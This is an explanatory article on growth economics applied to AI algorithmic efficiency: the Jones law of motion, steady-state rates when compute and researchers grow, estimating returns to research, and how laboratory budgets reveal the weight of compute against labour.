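# Steady-state rates of algorithmic progress when researchers and compute both grow

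## Algorithmic efficiency and the idea that discoveries get harder

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models have improved over the past decade partly because developers bought more compute and partly because researchers learned to get more out of each operation through better network designs, training procedures, and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gain per operation, and by most estimates it has grown several-fold a year. A standard equation in growth economics links the pace of such progress to the research effort behind it. Under that equation, if effort grows exponentially, the pace converges on a constant, called the steady-state rate of algorithmic progress, or steady rate for short.

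### Efficiency and effective compute

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory in 2023 uses 9 × 10²³ operations on a model that scores 70% on a test. In 2025, another team using newer methods gets the same score with 3 × 10²³ operations. The newer methods need a third of the compute, so if algorithmic efficiency, A, was 1 in 2023, it is 3 in 2025. The choice of base year is arbitrary because only the ratio matters.

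A team could also spend the full 9 × 10²³ operations on the newer methods and get a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁴ with the older ones. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute, which is efficiency multiplied by physical compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a real example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its much older GPT-3, yet it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a more extreme case, described in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic matched the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with downloadable weights, using roughly a fiftieth of the operations.

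Writing efficiency as one number assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some important methods do not. The clearest example is the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Epoch AI puts the saving at 6.3× for training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and at 26× for runs thirty times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the source of those experiments, attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to that switch. So some of the progress that seems to come from new discoveries may come from an old one that saves a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Epoch AI also suspects that better data accounts for most of the improvement, which would make "algorithmic" a loose label. A is still usable, but any value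 of A applies only to a particular test and scale.

### Yearly multiples, growth rates and doubling times

People usually quote efficiency gains as yearly multiples. A gain of 3× a year means the compute needed for a fixed score falls to a third each year. The mathematics is easier with the continuous growth rate, g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. The doubling time in years is then ln(2)/g, or about 0.693/g.

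| Yearly multiple | Growth rate g | Doubling time | Compute for the same score after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.69 | 12 months | 1/8 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 1/27 |
| 6× | 1.79 | 4.6 months | 1/216 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1/1,000 |

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year, a continuous rate of 1.61. If efficiency also triples each year, a rate of 1.10, effective compute grows at a rate of 2.71, or 15× a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth extend well past the end of the table. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3× to 60× a year.

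### The Jones law of motion

The equation that connects these rates to research goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was concerned with whole economies, and there A stood for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Other researchers have since applied the equation to computer chips, crops and medicine, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* carries it over to AI software. With A as algorithmic efficiency and F as research effort, it reads

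$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{-\beta} F^{\lambda}$$

The left side is g, the growth rate of efficiency at a given moment. Research effort is whatever goes into the search for improvements. Economists mostly count researchers, while in AI the computation spent on experiments plausibly belongs in F too. (The letter varies from paper to paper: I, R, S and E all appear in place of F.)

The constant θ is what the growth rate would be if A and F both equalled 1. Its value depends on the units, so anyone who counts researchers in thousands instead of individually has to change θ.

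The parallelisation exponent, λ, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when effort at a given moment rises by 1%. Doubling effort doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work or because the additional recruits are less able. A value above 1 is possible in principle, if researchers make each other more productive.

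The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past progress affects future progress. If efficiency is 1% higher and effort is unchanged, the growth rate is β% lower. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. At β = 0.2 it falls by 13% per doubling, and at β = 3 it falls by 87.5%.

What β does is easiest to see when effort never changes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by collecting the terms in A on one side, which gives

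$$\frac{d(A^{\beta})}{dt} = \beta\,\theta\, F^{\lambda}$$

With F constant, $A^{\beta}$ rises by the same amount every year. If β = 1 and efficiency starts at 1 and gains 1 a year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the growth is not exponential.

Some papers write the law in terms of the absolute increase in A:

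$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by A recovers the first form, with β = 1 − φ. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, admits to switching between the two forms from paper to paper, and the choice affects what "harder" means. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers make the next absolute gain, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. In this literature, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, meaning that constant effort yields shrinking percentage gains, even if absolute gains are getting easier.

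The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. If effort doubles once and stays doubled, efficiency eventually reaches 2^r times what it would otherwise have been. If effort keeps growing exponentially, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times the growth rate of effort.

### Romer's case: no added difficulty

Jones wrote his equation to correct an earlier one. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate is θF. A fixed number of researchers then produces a fixed growth rate forever, because past discoveries never make the next percentage gain harder to achieve.

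In Romer's case, doubling research effort doubles g. If efficiency is tripling each year and effort then doubles, g rises from 1.10 to 2.20 and efficiency grows ninefold a year. After another doubling, it grows 81-fold a year. If effort rises exponentially, so does the growth rate. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that this is strongly at odds with the economic history of the twentieth century, when the number of researchers rose enormously while growth rates in rich countries stayed roughly flat. If β is above zero, even slightly, and effort grows at a steady rate, the acceleration dies away.

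In the late 1990s, several economists proposed another explanation, that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so effort per product need not rise. Romer's equation could then hold for each product even if it appeared to fail for the economy as a whole. Jones showed that this explanation works only if the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population, which is a demanding condition. Still, the possibility meant that economists could not use national totals to settle whether β is above zero and had to study single technologies.

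### The evidence that β is above zero

The best-known case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Their 2017 working paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measures output by chip density, which it treats as having doubled every two years since 1971, a constant continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. To measure input, the economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, in which a lower-paid and presumably less able recruit counts for less. Partly for that reason, they set λ = 1. Research productivity,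 which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by 6.8% a year, and it fell more slowly when they set λ = 0.75. Under Romer's equation, research productivity should have stayed constant and the growth rate of chip density should have risen 18-fold.

The factor of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. A narrower count of semiconductor research gives 8, a broader one gives 26, and Intel alone gives 347. All of these suggest that discoveries get harder, as do most of the other cases in the working paper: yields of corn, soybeans and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales of listed American companies. One of the two measures for cotton goes against the trend.

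Chips have unusually mild diminishing returns to research, even though their research productivity fell quickly. With λ = 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A, so the Moore's law figures give a β of about 0.2 (the 6.8% decline divided by the 35% growth). This is the lowest positive value in the collection, and it corresponds to returns of r = 5. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry increased its research effort quickly and made a great deal of progress. A field can have mild diminishing returns and still need vastly more researchers than it once did, and AI software may well be such a field.

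The American economy as a whole is at the other end of the range. Its effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. The published paper's central estimate is β ≈ 3.1 with λ = 1, which gives r ≈ 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the same data, allowing for random fluctuations and leaving λ free, and got r ≈ 0.25, or a gain of about 19% per doubling.

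The two figures are fairly close, but the refit also showed that the data support only weak conclusions. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so smoothly between 1948 and 2014 that their correlation is 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations are worth about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the measured number of researchers has no effect on productivity. If growth stays flat while effort rises, either each further gain takes more research effort or the measured effort never drove the gains. The American productivity data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The belief that research causes progress has to rest on other grounds, and given that belief, the estimate of β is well above zero.

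Erdil and colleagues extend the criticism to the other technologies in the study, noting that earlier critics had singled out the choice of inputs for Moore's law. It seems easy to believe that research causes progress in chips, since transistors don't shrink by themselves. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* raises a different objection, that ideas may only have become harder to sell. This has some force against national productivity figures, which reflect an invention only once businesses use it, but much less against the number of transistors per chip or the number of operations needed to reach a given test score.

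If AI software obeys the same law, it is puzzling that its measured efficiency has kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which they describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular. Some of the regularity in later estimates is built in by assumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that a well-known model of progress in language models assumed exponential growth. Still, there is no sign of the slowdown that constant effort would have brought. With β = 1 and constant effort, a 44-fold gain cuts the growth rate to a forty-fourth of its starting value. Even with the smaller β of Moore's law, the rate would have dropped by more than half.

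## The steady rate when researchers and compute both grow

AI laboratories have hired more people and bought more chips year after year. The steady rate is the rate of efficiency growth at which this extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

### Deriving the rate

The law sets the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, equal to $\theta A^{-\beta}F^{\lambda}$. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

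$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln F$$

The next step is to differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of a quantity's logarithm is its growth rate, and θ drops out because it is constant:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_F - \beta g_A$$

This equation holds at every moment, whether or not growth has settled. The left side is the percentage rate at which progress is speeding up or slowing down. Growing effort pushes it up and rising efficiency pulls it down. If efficiency is growing slowly, the first term is larger and progress speeds up, which enlarges the second term until the two are equal. If efficiency is growing too fast for the effort behind it, progress slows until they are equal. At that point the left side is zero, so

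$$\beta g_A = \lambda g_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_F = r\, g_F$$

The steady rate is therefore the growth rate of effort multiplied by the returns to research. Jones's formula for whole economies, n/(1 − φ), where n is population growth, is the special case in which λ = 1 and a fixed share of the workforce does research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same steps for AI. Economists call the result a balanced growth path, a state in which every quantity grows at its own constant rate.

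### Adding compute

Research effort in AI combines people and experiments. The simplest way to combine them is

$$F = K^{\varepsilon} L^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where K is experiment compute, L is researcher labour and ε is the compute weight, a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Taking logarithms and differentiating again gives $g_F = \varepsilon g_K + (1-\varepsilon) g_L$, so effort grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of its two inputs. Substituting this into the steady rate gives

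$$g_A = r\,[\,\varepsilon g_K + (1-\varepsilon) g_L\,]$$

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, nothing is lost by making the weights add up to one, because effort is only an index and has no natural unit. For example, if F were $K^{0.8}L^{0.8}$, doubling both inputs would roughly triple effort. But that expression equals $(K^{0.5}L^{0.5})^{1.6}$, and the 1.6 can go into λ.

Informal versions of the two-input formula were circulating among AI forecasters by early 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, mostly treat compute as the only input, which means setting ε = 1. They consider it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and the assumption keeps the algebra short. An appendix adds human researchers and derives the formula above. Cunningham and colleagues include a third input, the compute that runs AI systems as research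 assistants, which adds another term to the average.

Doubling times make the formula easier to use. If $T_A$, $T_K$ and $T_L$ are the doubling times of efficiency, compute and labour, then

$$\frac{1}{T_A} = r\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T_K} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{T_L}\right)$$

In words, one can count the doublings of each input per year, average them using the weights, and multiply by r.

To use illustrative round numbers, suppose experiment compute grows 8× a year (three doublings) and the number of researchers grows 2× a year (one doubling). With ε = 0.5, effort grows 4× a year (two doublings). If λ = 1 and β = 2, then r = 0.5 and efficiency doubles once a year. Under the law, this rate stays constant because each year the fourfold rise in effort multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 4, while the doubling of efficiency divides it by 2² = 4.

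Changing the inputs while keeping the exponents gives the following long-run rates.

| | Compute growth | Researcher growth | Effort growth | Efficiency growth | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8× a year | 2× a year | 4× a year | 2× a year | 12 months |
| Researchers stop growing | 8× | none | 2.8× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Compute slows | 2× | 2× | 2× | 1.4× | 24 months |
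| Both stop growing | none | none | none | fades towards zero | keeps lengthening |

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the inputs grow exponentially. Suppose instead that a laboratory hires 100 researchers every year. That doubles a staff of 100 but adds only 10% to a staff of 1,000, so the growth rate of labour keeps falling. If compute also rises by a fixed amount each year, the growth rates of effort and efficiency both fall towards zero. The result also depends heavily on what counts as an input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a variant that measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, so extra research compute adds nothing if frontier training runs grow just as fast.

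The exponents also have to stay constant, or at least change slowly. They may not, because some kinds of efficiency have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already achieve half of the possible efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. If enough parts of the software approach such limits, β rises, r falls, and the steady rate falls even though the inputs grow as fast as before.

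θ dropped out of the derivation only because it was constant. If it grows at a rate $g_\theta$, the steady rate becomes $(\lambda g_F + g_\theta)/\beta$. θ could easily grow. Erdil and colleagues mention better scientific equipment and discoveries that spill over from neighbouring fields, both of which can make researchers more productive without adding to their number. With θ growing, some progress would continue even if measured effort stopped growing.

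The requirement that β be above zero rules out Romer's case, in which growth never settles. A steady rate exists even when β is positive but very small, though it may not matter much in practice. With λ = 1 and β = 0.01, r is 100, and a field that starts with ordinary growth rates would look like Romer's case for a long time before the difficulty of new discoveries began to hold back its growth.

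The most contentious assumption for AI is that labour and compute don't depend on A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI systems do the research, and total AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. Substituting this for L in a labour-only version of the law changes the exponent on A in the growth-rate equation from −β to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, so it never converges to a steady rate. Better AI also creates a weaker feedback by bringing in revenue that pays for more compute.

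With feedback, $\beta g_A = \lambda g_F$ still holds whenever efficiency grows at a constant rate, but it no longer predicts that rate, because $g_F$ can't be found first and then used to calculate $g_A$. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that there is no feedback of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues consider the steady rate a reasonable benchmark for the historical record, which has been smooth, but do not expect it to hold if AI progress starts to speed up AI research. They also cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but assuming no feedback seems to have been safer in 2020 than it is now.

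### Raising the level without raising the rate

Several things that one might expect to matter are missing from the formula. It contains neither θ nor the size of the research workforce, only the workforce's growth rate. To see what these things do affect, one can put the steady rate back into the Jones law and solve for A:

$$A^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta}{r\, g_F}\right)^{1/\beta} F^{\,r}$$

This is the level of efficiency along the steady path. Everything in the brackets is constant, so A* grows only because $F^r$ grows. Its growth rate is r times that of effort, as before. Jones derives the equivalent expression for output per worker.

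If θ doubles, perhaps because a new tool makes all research permanently twice as productive, A* rises by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. A one-off doubling of effort raises A* by a factor of $2^r$, through the $F^r$ term. Neither change affects the long-run growth rate, so economists call these level effects rather than growth effects.

In the round-number example, efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every six months. Suppose a government programme doubles research effort overnight. Because λ = 1, the growth rate of efficiency immediately doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 a year. The additional discoveries make later ones harder, so the growth rate then falls back towards 0.69. By the time it has settled, efficiency is about 1.41 times what it would have been without the programme, which is a lead of six months.

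The lead equals the doubling time of effort because doubling effort today puts it six months ahead of where it would have been, and efficiency eventually ends up six months ahead too. The lead is the same for any value of r, since higher returns make the gain in efficiency larger but also make efficiency grow faster. When effort is already doubling quickly, a one-off doubling brings efficiency gains forward by only a short time.

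The growth rate of effort also appears in the denominator of the level formula. If two fields have the same effort today, the one whose effort has grown faster has lower efficiency, because it has had less time to accumulate discoveries. With β = 2, a field whose effort has grown twice as fast has an efficiency lower by a factor of 1.41, but it is catching up because its steady rate is twice as high.

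A research subsidy that moves more of a country's workforce into laboratories makes the country richer than it would have been, but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Jones (1995), in a companion to the paper that introduced the law, describes the long-run growth rate as "invariant to conventional government policies". Many growth theorists found this unwelcome because they had hoped to explain how policy could raise growth, and this was part of the appeal of the models with a growing number of products.

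Level effects can be large. With r = 1, a tenfold increase in effort eventually makes efficiency ten times as high. A long series of level effects can also look exactly like steady growth. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* applies this to the United States since 1950, where both education and the share of people doing research have risen. Growth can stay constant at a rate above its long-run value while those increases last, but they can't last forever, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%.

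The same is true of AI. A young field can multiply its workforce for years by recruiting from physics, finance and the rest of the software industry, and the steady-rate formula applies as long as that growth is exponential. The formula doesn't predict how long the inputs can keep growing exponentially.

### Constant progress needs growing inputs

For given exponents, the steady rate rises only if compute or labour grows faster. If a laboratory stays at 10,000 researchers and a fixed number of chips, however large, its percentage gains will shrink. It has to keep expanding to hold them constant.

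Whitfill and colleagues use this reasoning to ask what would happen if compute growth slowed. Their measure of progress is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long people take over them, that AI agents complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. They model the time horizon as a function of effective compute, so growth in compute counts twice, once through larger training runs and once through the experiments that improve efficiency. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate $g_K$, and experiments are the only research input, then

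$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(1 + r)\, g_K$$

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they add human researchers whose numbers keep growing as before, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is so small partly because researchers affect only the efficiency term, while the training runs themselves still grow at the slower rate.

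Small changes in a growth rate lead to long delays. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These figures are best read as an illustration of the model, since the model assumes no acceleration from AI systems that do research themselves.

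### Estimating the returns by division

So far the returns to research have been a given and the steady rate has been the result. In practice, people more often know the growth rates and want to find r. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_F} = \frac{g_A}{\varepsilon g_K + (1-\varepsilon) g_L}$$

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It is appealing because it needs only two average growth rates, while fitting the law statistically requires at least four observations of efficiency and a record of effort between them. They recommend it only for rough calculations and checked it against more careful methods in several fields.

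| Field | Measure of effort | r by division | r from fitting the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | Effective number of researchers | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of new versions per day | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 |
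| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 |

Division gives the higher figure in every row, usually by a modest amount. The close agreement for reinforcement learning is less reassuring than it looks. For the last three fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for efficiency growth, so they had to start from assumptions about plausible parameter values. They deliberately chose assumptions under which efficiency and effort typically grow exponentially together, and division is correct under those conditions. The fitted values also have very wide ranges, such as 0.25 to 3.1 for linear programming.

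Stockfish has much better data, and there division is wrong by a factor of about three. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives 2.4. The fitted exponents are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. With those values, 23% growth in effort supports a steady rate of only about 19% a year, far below the growth that actually occurred. The derivative equation from the start of the derivation shows what should have been happening:

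$$\lambda g_F - \beta g_A \approx 0.39 \times 23\% - 0.48 \times 55\% \approx -17\%$$

In other words, if the fit is right, the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency was on average shrinking by around a sixth each year. Dividing the two growth rates treats a passing rate as a settled one. (The fit has its own difficulties. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and no smooth equation produces a jump like that.)

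Erdil and colleagues explain when this kind of error is likely. Division is exact if efficiency and effort both grow exponentially. It also works well if effort rises continuously and λ is large, because $A^\beta$ grows in proportion to the accumulated total of $F^\lambda$. When λ is large, the most recent and highest values of effort make up nearly all of that total, so efficiency closely follows current effort. When λ is small, as it seems to be for Stockfish, effort from years ago counts for almost as much as effort today, and the estimate depends heavily on where the field started. Anyone who knows λ can avoid the problem by using the accumulated total instead of current effort.

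No method of calculating r can correct for a wrong measure of effort. This error is especially likely in new fields, where a narrow measure starts from a low base and can grow much faster than a broad one. For chess programs, counting only the people who work on the best few programs would probably give a lower r than counting everyone who works on game-playing software. Spending is a risky measure too, because twice the money doesn't buy twice the research if salaries go up.

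The most obvious mistake in estimating r for AI is to leave out compute. In the round-number example, the true value of r is 0.5, but a researcher who counted only people would see efficiency and staff both doubling every year and conclude that r = 1. That estimate is too high because it attributes some of the progress from additional experiments to human effort.

Including compute fixes this only if the compute weight is known, and growth rates alone aren't enough to determine it. The example's figures fit r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, but they fit equally well with r = 1 and ε = 0, where only people matter, or with r = 1/3 and ε = 1, where only compute does. Steady growth rates also aren't enough to estimate λ and β separately, because doubling both exponents leaves the steady rate unchanged. Estimating r for AI software therefore requires three growth rates and a value for ε from some other source.

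## How fast the inputs grow and how much each counts

AI laboratories rarely publish how many researchers they employ or how much compute they use for experiments, so outsiders estimate both from tax filings, headcount databases and press reports of company budgets. OpenAI is the best documented, so most of the figures below are for OpenAI, mainly from the period after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

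### Experiment compute

OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 between 2022 and 2025, or 3.7× a year. This is a natural value for $g_K$, but it understates growth in operations, because chips improve and a dollar buys more operations each year. If a dollar bought 30% more operations every year, operations grew at a rate of 1.56, or 4.8× a year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how many operations OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, leaving out the compute that serves users. They started with the company's spending, drawn from the tax forms it filed as a non-profit and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them. The resulting series grows at nearly the same rate as METR's time horizon, which doubles about every seven months,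 or 3.3× a year (a continuous rate of 1.19). The world's total stock of AI computing power grows equally fast, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

These series include final training runs, which don't belong in experiment compute, but the error is probably small. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the share seems similar at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented language models. Even if that share had just fallen from 20% to 10%, the growth factor for experiment compute would be only 12.5% larger than the one for total compute.

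The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company's compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold, from 2.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This shows no obvious slowdown, but the expense includes serving customers, and revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. If the cost of serving customers grew faster than the total, spending on research grew less than 3.8-fold.

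### Researcher labour

OpenAI's staff counts since 2022 give a $g_L$ of about 0.85, or 2.3× a year. Other estimates differ surprisingly widely. Whitfill and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to put OpenAI's growth at only 1.6× a year, a $g_L$ of 0.47. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of 2× to 3× a year for the total staff of leading laboratories between 2023 and 2025. Over three years, a workforce would grow about fourfold at 1.6× a year and 27-fold at 3×.

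Most of these figures count all employees. Total headcount grows at the same rate as research staff if researchers remain a constant share of employees, but a laboratory that starts selling a popular product also needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. OpenAI was mainly a research organisation before ChatGPT, so its total headcount has probably grown faster than its research staff.

The average ability of recruits may also fall as a laboratory expands. In early 2025, one informal calculation among AI forecasters started with a workforce tripling each year and cut this to 2× for declining quality. It then cut the 2× to 1.6× ($2^{0.7}$), because doubling the number of people achieves less than doubling their speed. Only the quality adjustment belongs in $g_L$ as defined here, because the Jones law already accounts for parallel work through the exponent λ. Using the 1.6× figure and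 also setting λ below 1 for the same reason would count the loss from parallel work twice.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly multiple | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | 2022–2025 | 3.7× | 1.30 |
| OpenAI's research and training compute, in operations | 2018–2025 | about 3.3× | 1.19 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8× | 1.34 |
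| Forecasters' guess for research compute | early 2025 | 4× | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's staff, from staff counts | 2022–2025 | 2.3× | 0.85 |
| OpenAI's staff, as used by Whitfill and colleagues | recent years | 1.6× | 0.47 |
| Total staff of leading laboratories | 2023–2025 | 2–3× | 0.69–1.10 |
| Forecasters' guess for quality-adjusted staff | early 2025 | 2× | 0.69 |

Counting only a laboratory's own inputs also leaves out research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and came from work on computer vision. OpenAI has also drawn heavily on academic research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the large laboratories, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort. Counting published papers includes outside researchers but doesn't directly measure compute. But many academic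 ideas may be of little use at the scale of a leading model, in which case the laboratory figures are less misleading than they seem. Nobody has good data on how much outside research contributes.

### Why a budget can reveal the compute weight

The remaining quantity is the compute weight, ε, the percentage by which effort rises when experiment compute alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe effort directly, but the budget of a laboratory that wants the most research for its money shows how it weighs spending on chips against spending on people.

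Suppose ε is 0.67 and a laboratory divides its research budget equally between compute and staff. If it moves 1% of the budget from staff to compute, compute rises by 2% and staff falls by 2%. Effort then changes by about 0.67 × 2% − 0.33 × 2%, a gain of 0.68% at no extra cost. The laboratory can keep gaining by moving money until the cost share of compute equals ε, or 67% of the budget, where another small shift gains nothing.

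The general proof takes three lines. Let p be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage. A firm that minimises the cost of a given amount of effort makes the last dollar equally productive in both uses:

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} = \frac{1}{w}\frac{\partial F}{\partial L}$$

Both prices are therefore proportional to the marginal products, and replacing one with the other in the cost share gives

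$$\frac{pK}{pK+wL} = \frac{K\,\partial F/\partial K}{K\,\partial F/\partial K + L\,\partial F/\partial L} = \frac{K}{F}\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} = \varepsilon$$

The middle step relies on the weights in F adding up to one, so that doubling both inputs doubles F.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about 700 million dollars on salaries and 1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 1/1.7, or 59%. This figure needs three adjustments. Salaries should cover only research staff, which raises compute's share, and should include the stock they receive, which lowers it. The 1 billion dollars also leaves out some research and development costs. The three adjustments bring the share to about 75%, and the main calculations below use 0.67, the midpoint of 59% and 75%. Cunningham and colleagues mention a separate estimate in which researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing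 models, which implies much the same share for compute.

The definition of research compute may matter more than the other adjustments. According to a press report cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024, which would put training at 3 billion dollars. If only a tenth of the combined 4 billion was spent on final training runs, the other 3.6 billion was spent on experiments, many of which the company counted as training. With salaries at 700 million dollars, the compute share would then be 84%, although including stock awards would lower it.

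The method also assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. In a chip shortage, a laboratory may be unable to get all the compute it wants. The last dollar spent on compute is then more productive than the last dollar spent on staff, and ε is higher than the cost share. A shortage of good researchers has the opposite effect. Even without shortages, a fast-growing company may have signed contracts for chips before hiring the people who will use them. Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares are still informative when firms optimise imperfectly, because they reflect the firm's beliefs about the value of each input. That is reasonable, but a firm's belief about its research process is weaker evidence than a measurement of it.

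In the appendix that adds researchers to their model, Whitfill and colleagues assign the 0.67 weight to labour, but it is compute's share. The mistake hardly affects their result. With compute growing at 3.3× a year and their other figures unchanged, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 42% with their weights and 46% with the weights swapped.

### Asking researchers instead

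The informal calculation from early 2025 instead derived the compute weight from a judgement, based on guesses and a few poll answers, that AI researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. If the pace of research is proportional to $K^x$, then $10^x = 2.5$ and x is 0.4. The answer depends a good deal on the guess, since a slowdown of 2 times would give 0.30 and a slowdown of 3 times would give 0.48.

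This 0.4 isn't directly comparable with the 0.67 from OpenAI's budget. The forecasters gave labour the remaining 0.6, but they measured labour in speed, so that doubling the number of people counts as $2^{0.7}$. In terms of headcount, the exponent on labour is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the pace of research is proportional to

$$K^{0.4}L^{0.42} \approx \left(K^{0.49}L^{0.51}\right)^{0.82}$$

In this form, the compute weight is 0.49 and λ is 0.82, so about a third of the gap between 0.4 and 0.67 comes from a difference in units.

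The rest of the gap could be a real disagreement or a difference between large and small changes. A laboratory's budget shows what a little more compute is worth to it now. The forecasters considered a tenfold cut, which could do more damage per percentage point because researchers would run out of ways to save compute. If so, the estimate for small changes should be below 0.4, which would widen the gap with the budget method.

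The choice of compute weight makes only a modest difference to $g_F$. With OpenAI's growth rates of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, a compute weight of 0.4 gives effort growth of 1.03 a year, 0.67 gives 1.15, and 0.75 gives 1.19. The range is narrow because the two growth rates are close. If staff grow at only 1.6× a year, it widens to between 0.80 and 1.09.

### AI systems as a third input

The third input that Cunningham and colleagues add is the compute that runs AI research assistants. Writing M for this compute and s for each input's share of research spending, the growth rate of effort is

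$$g_F = s_L g_L + s_K g_K + s_M g_M$$

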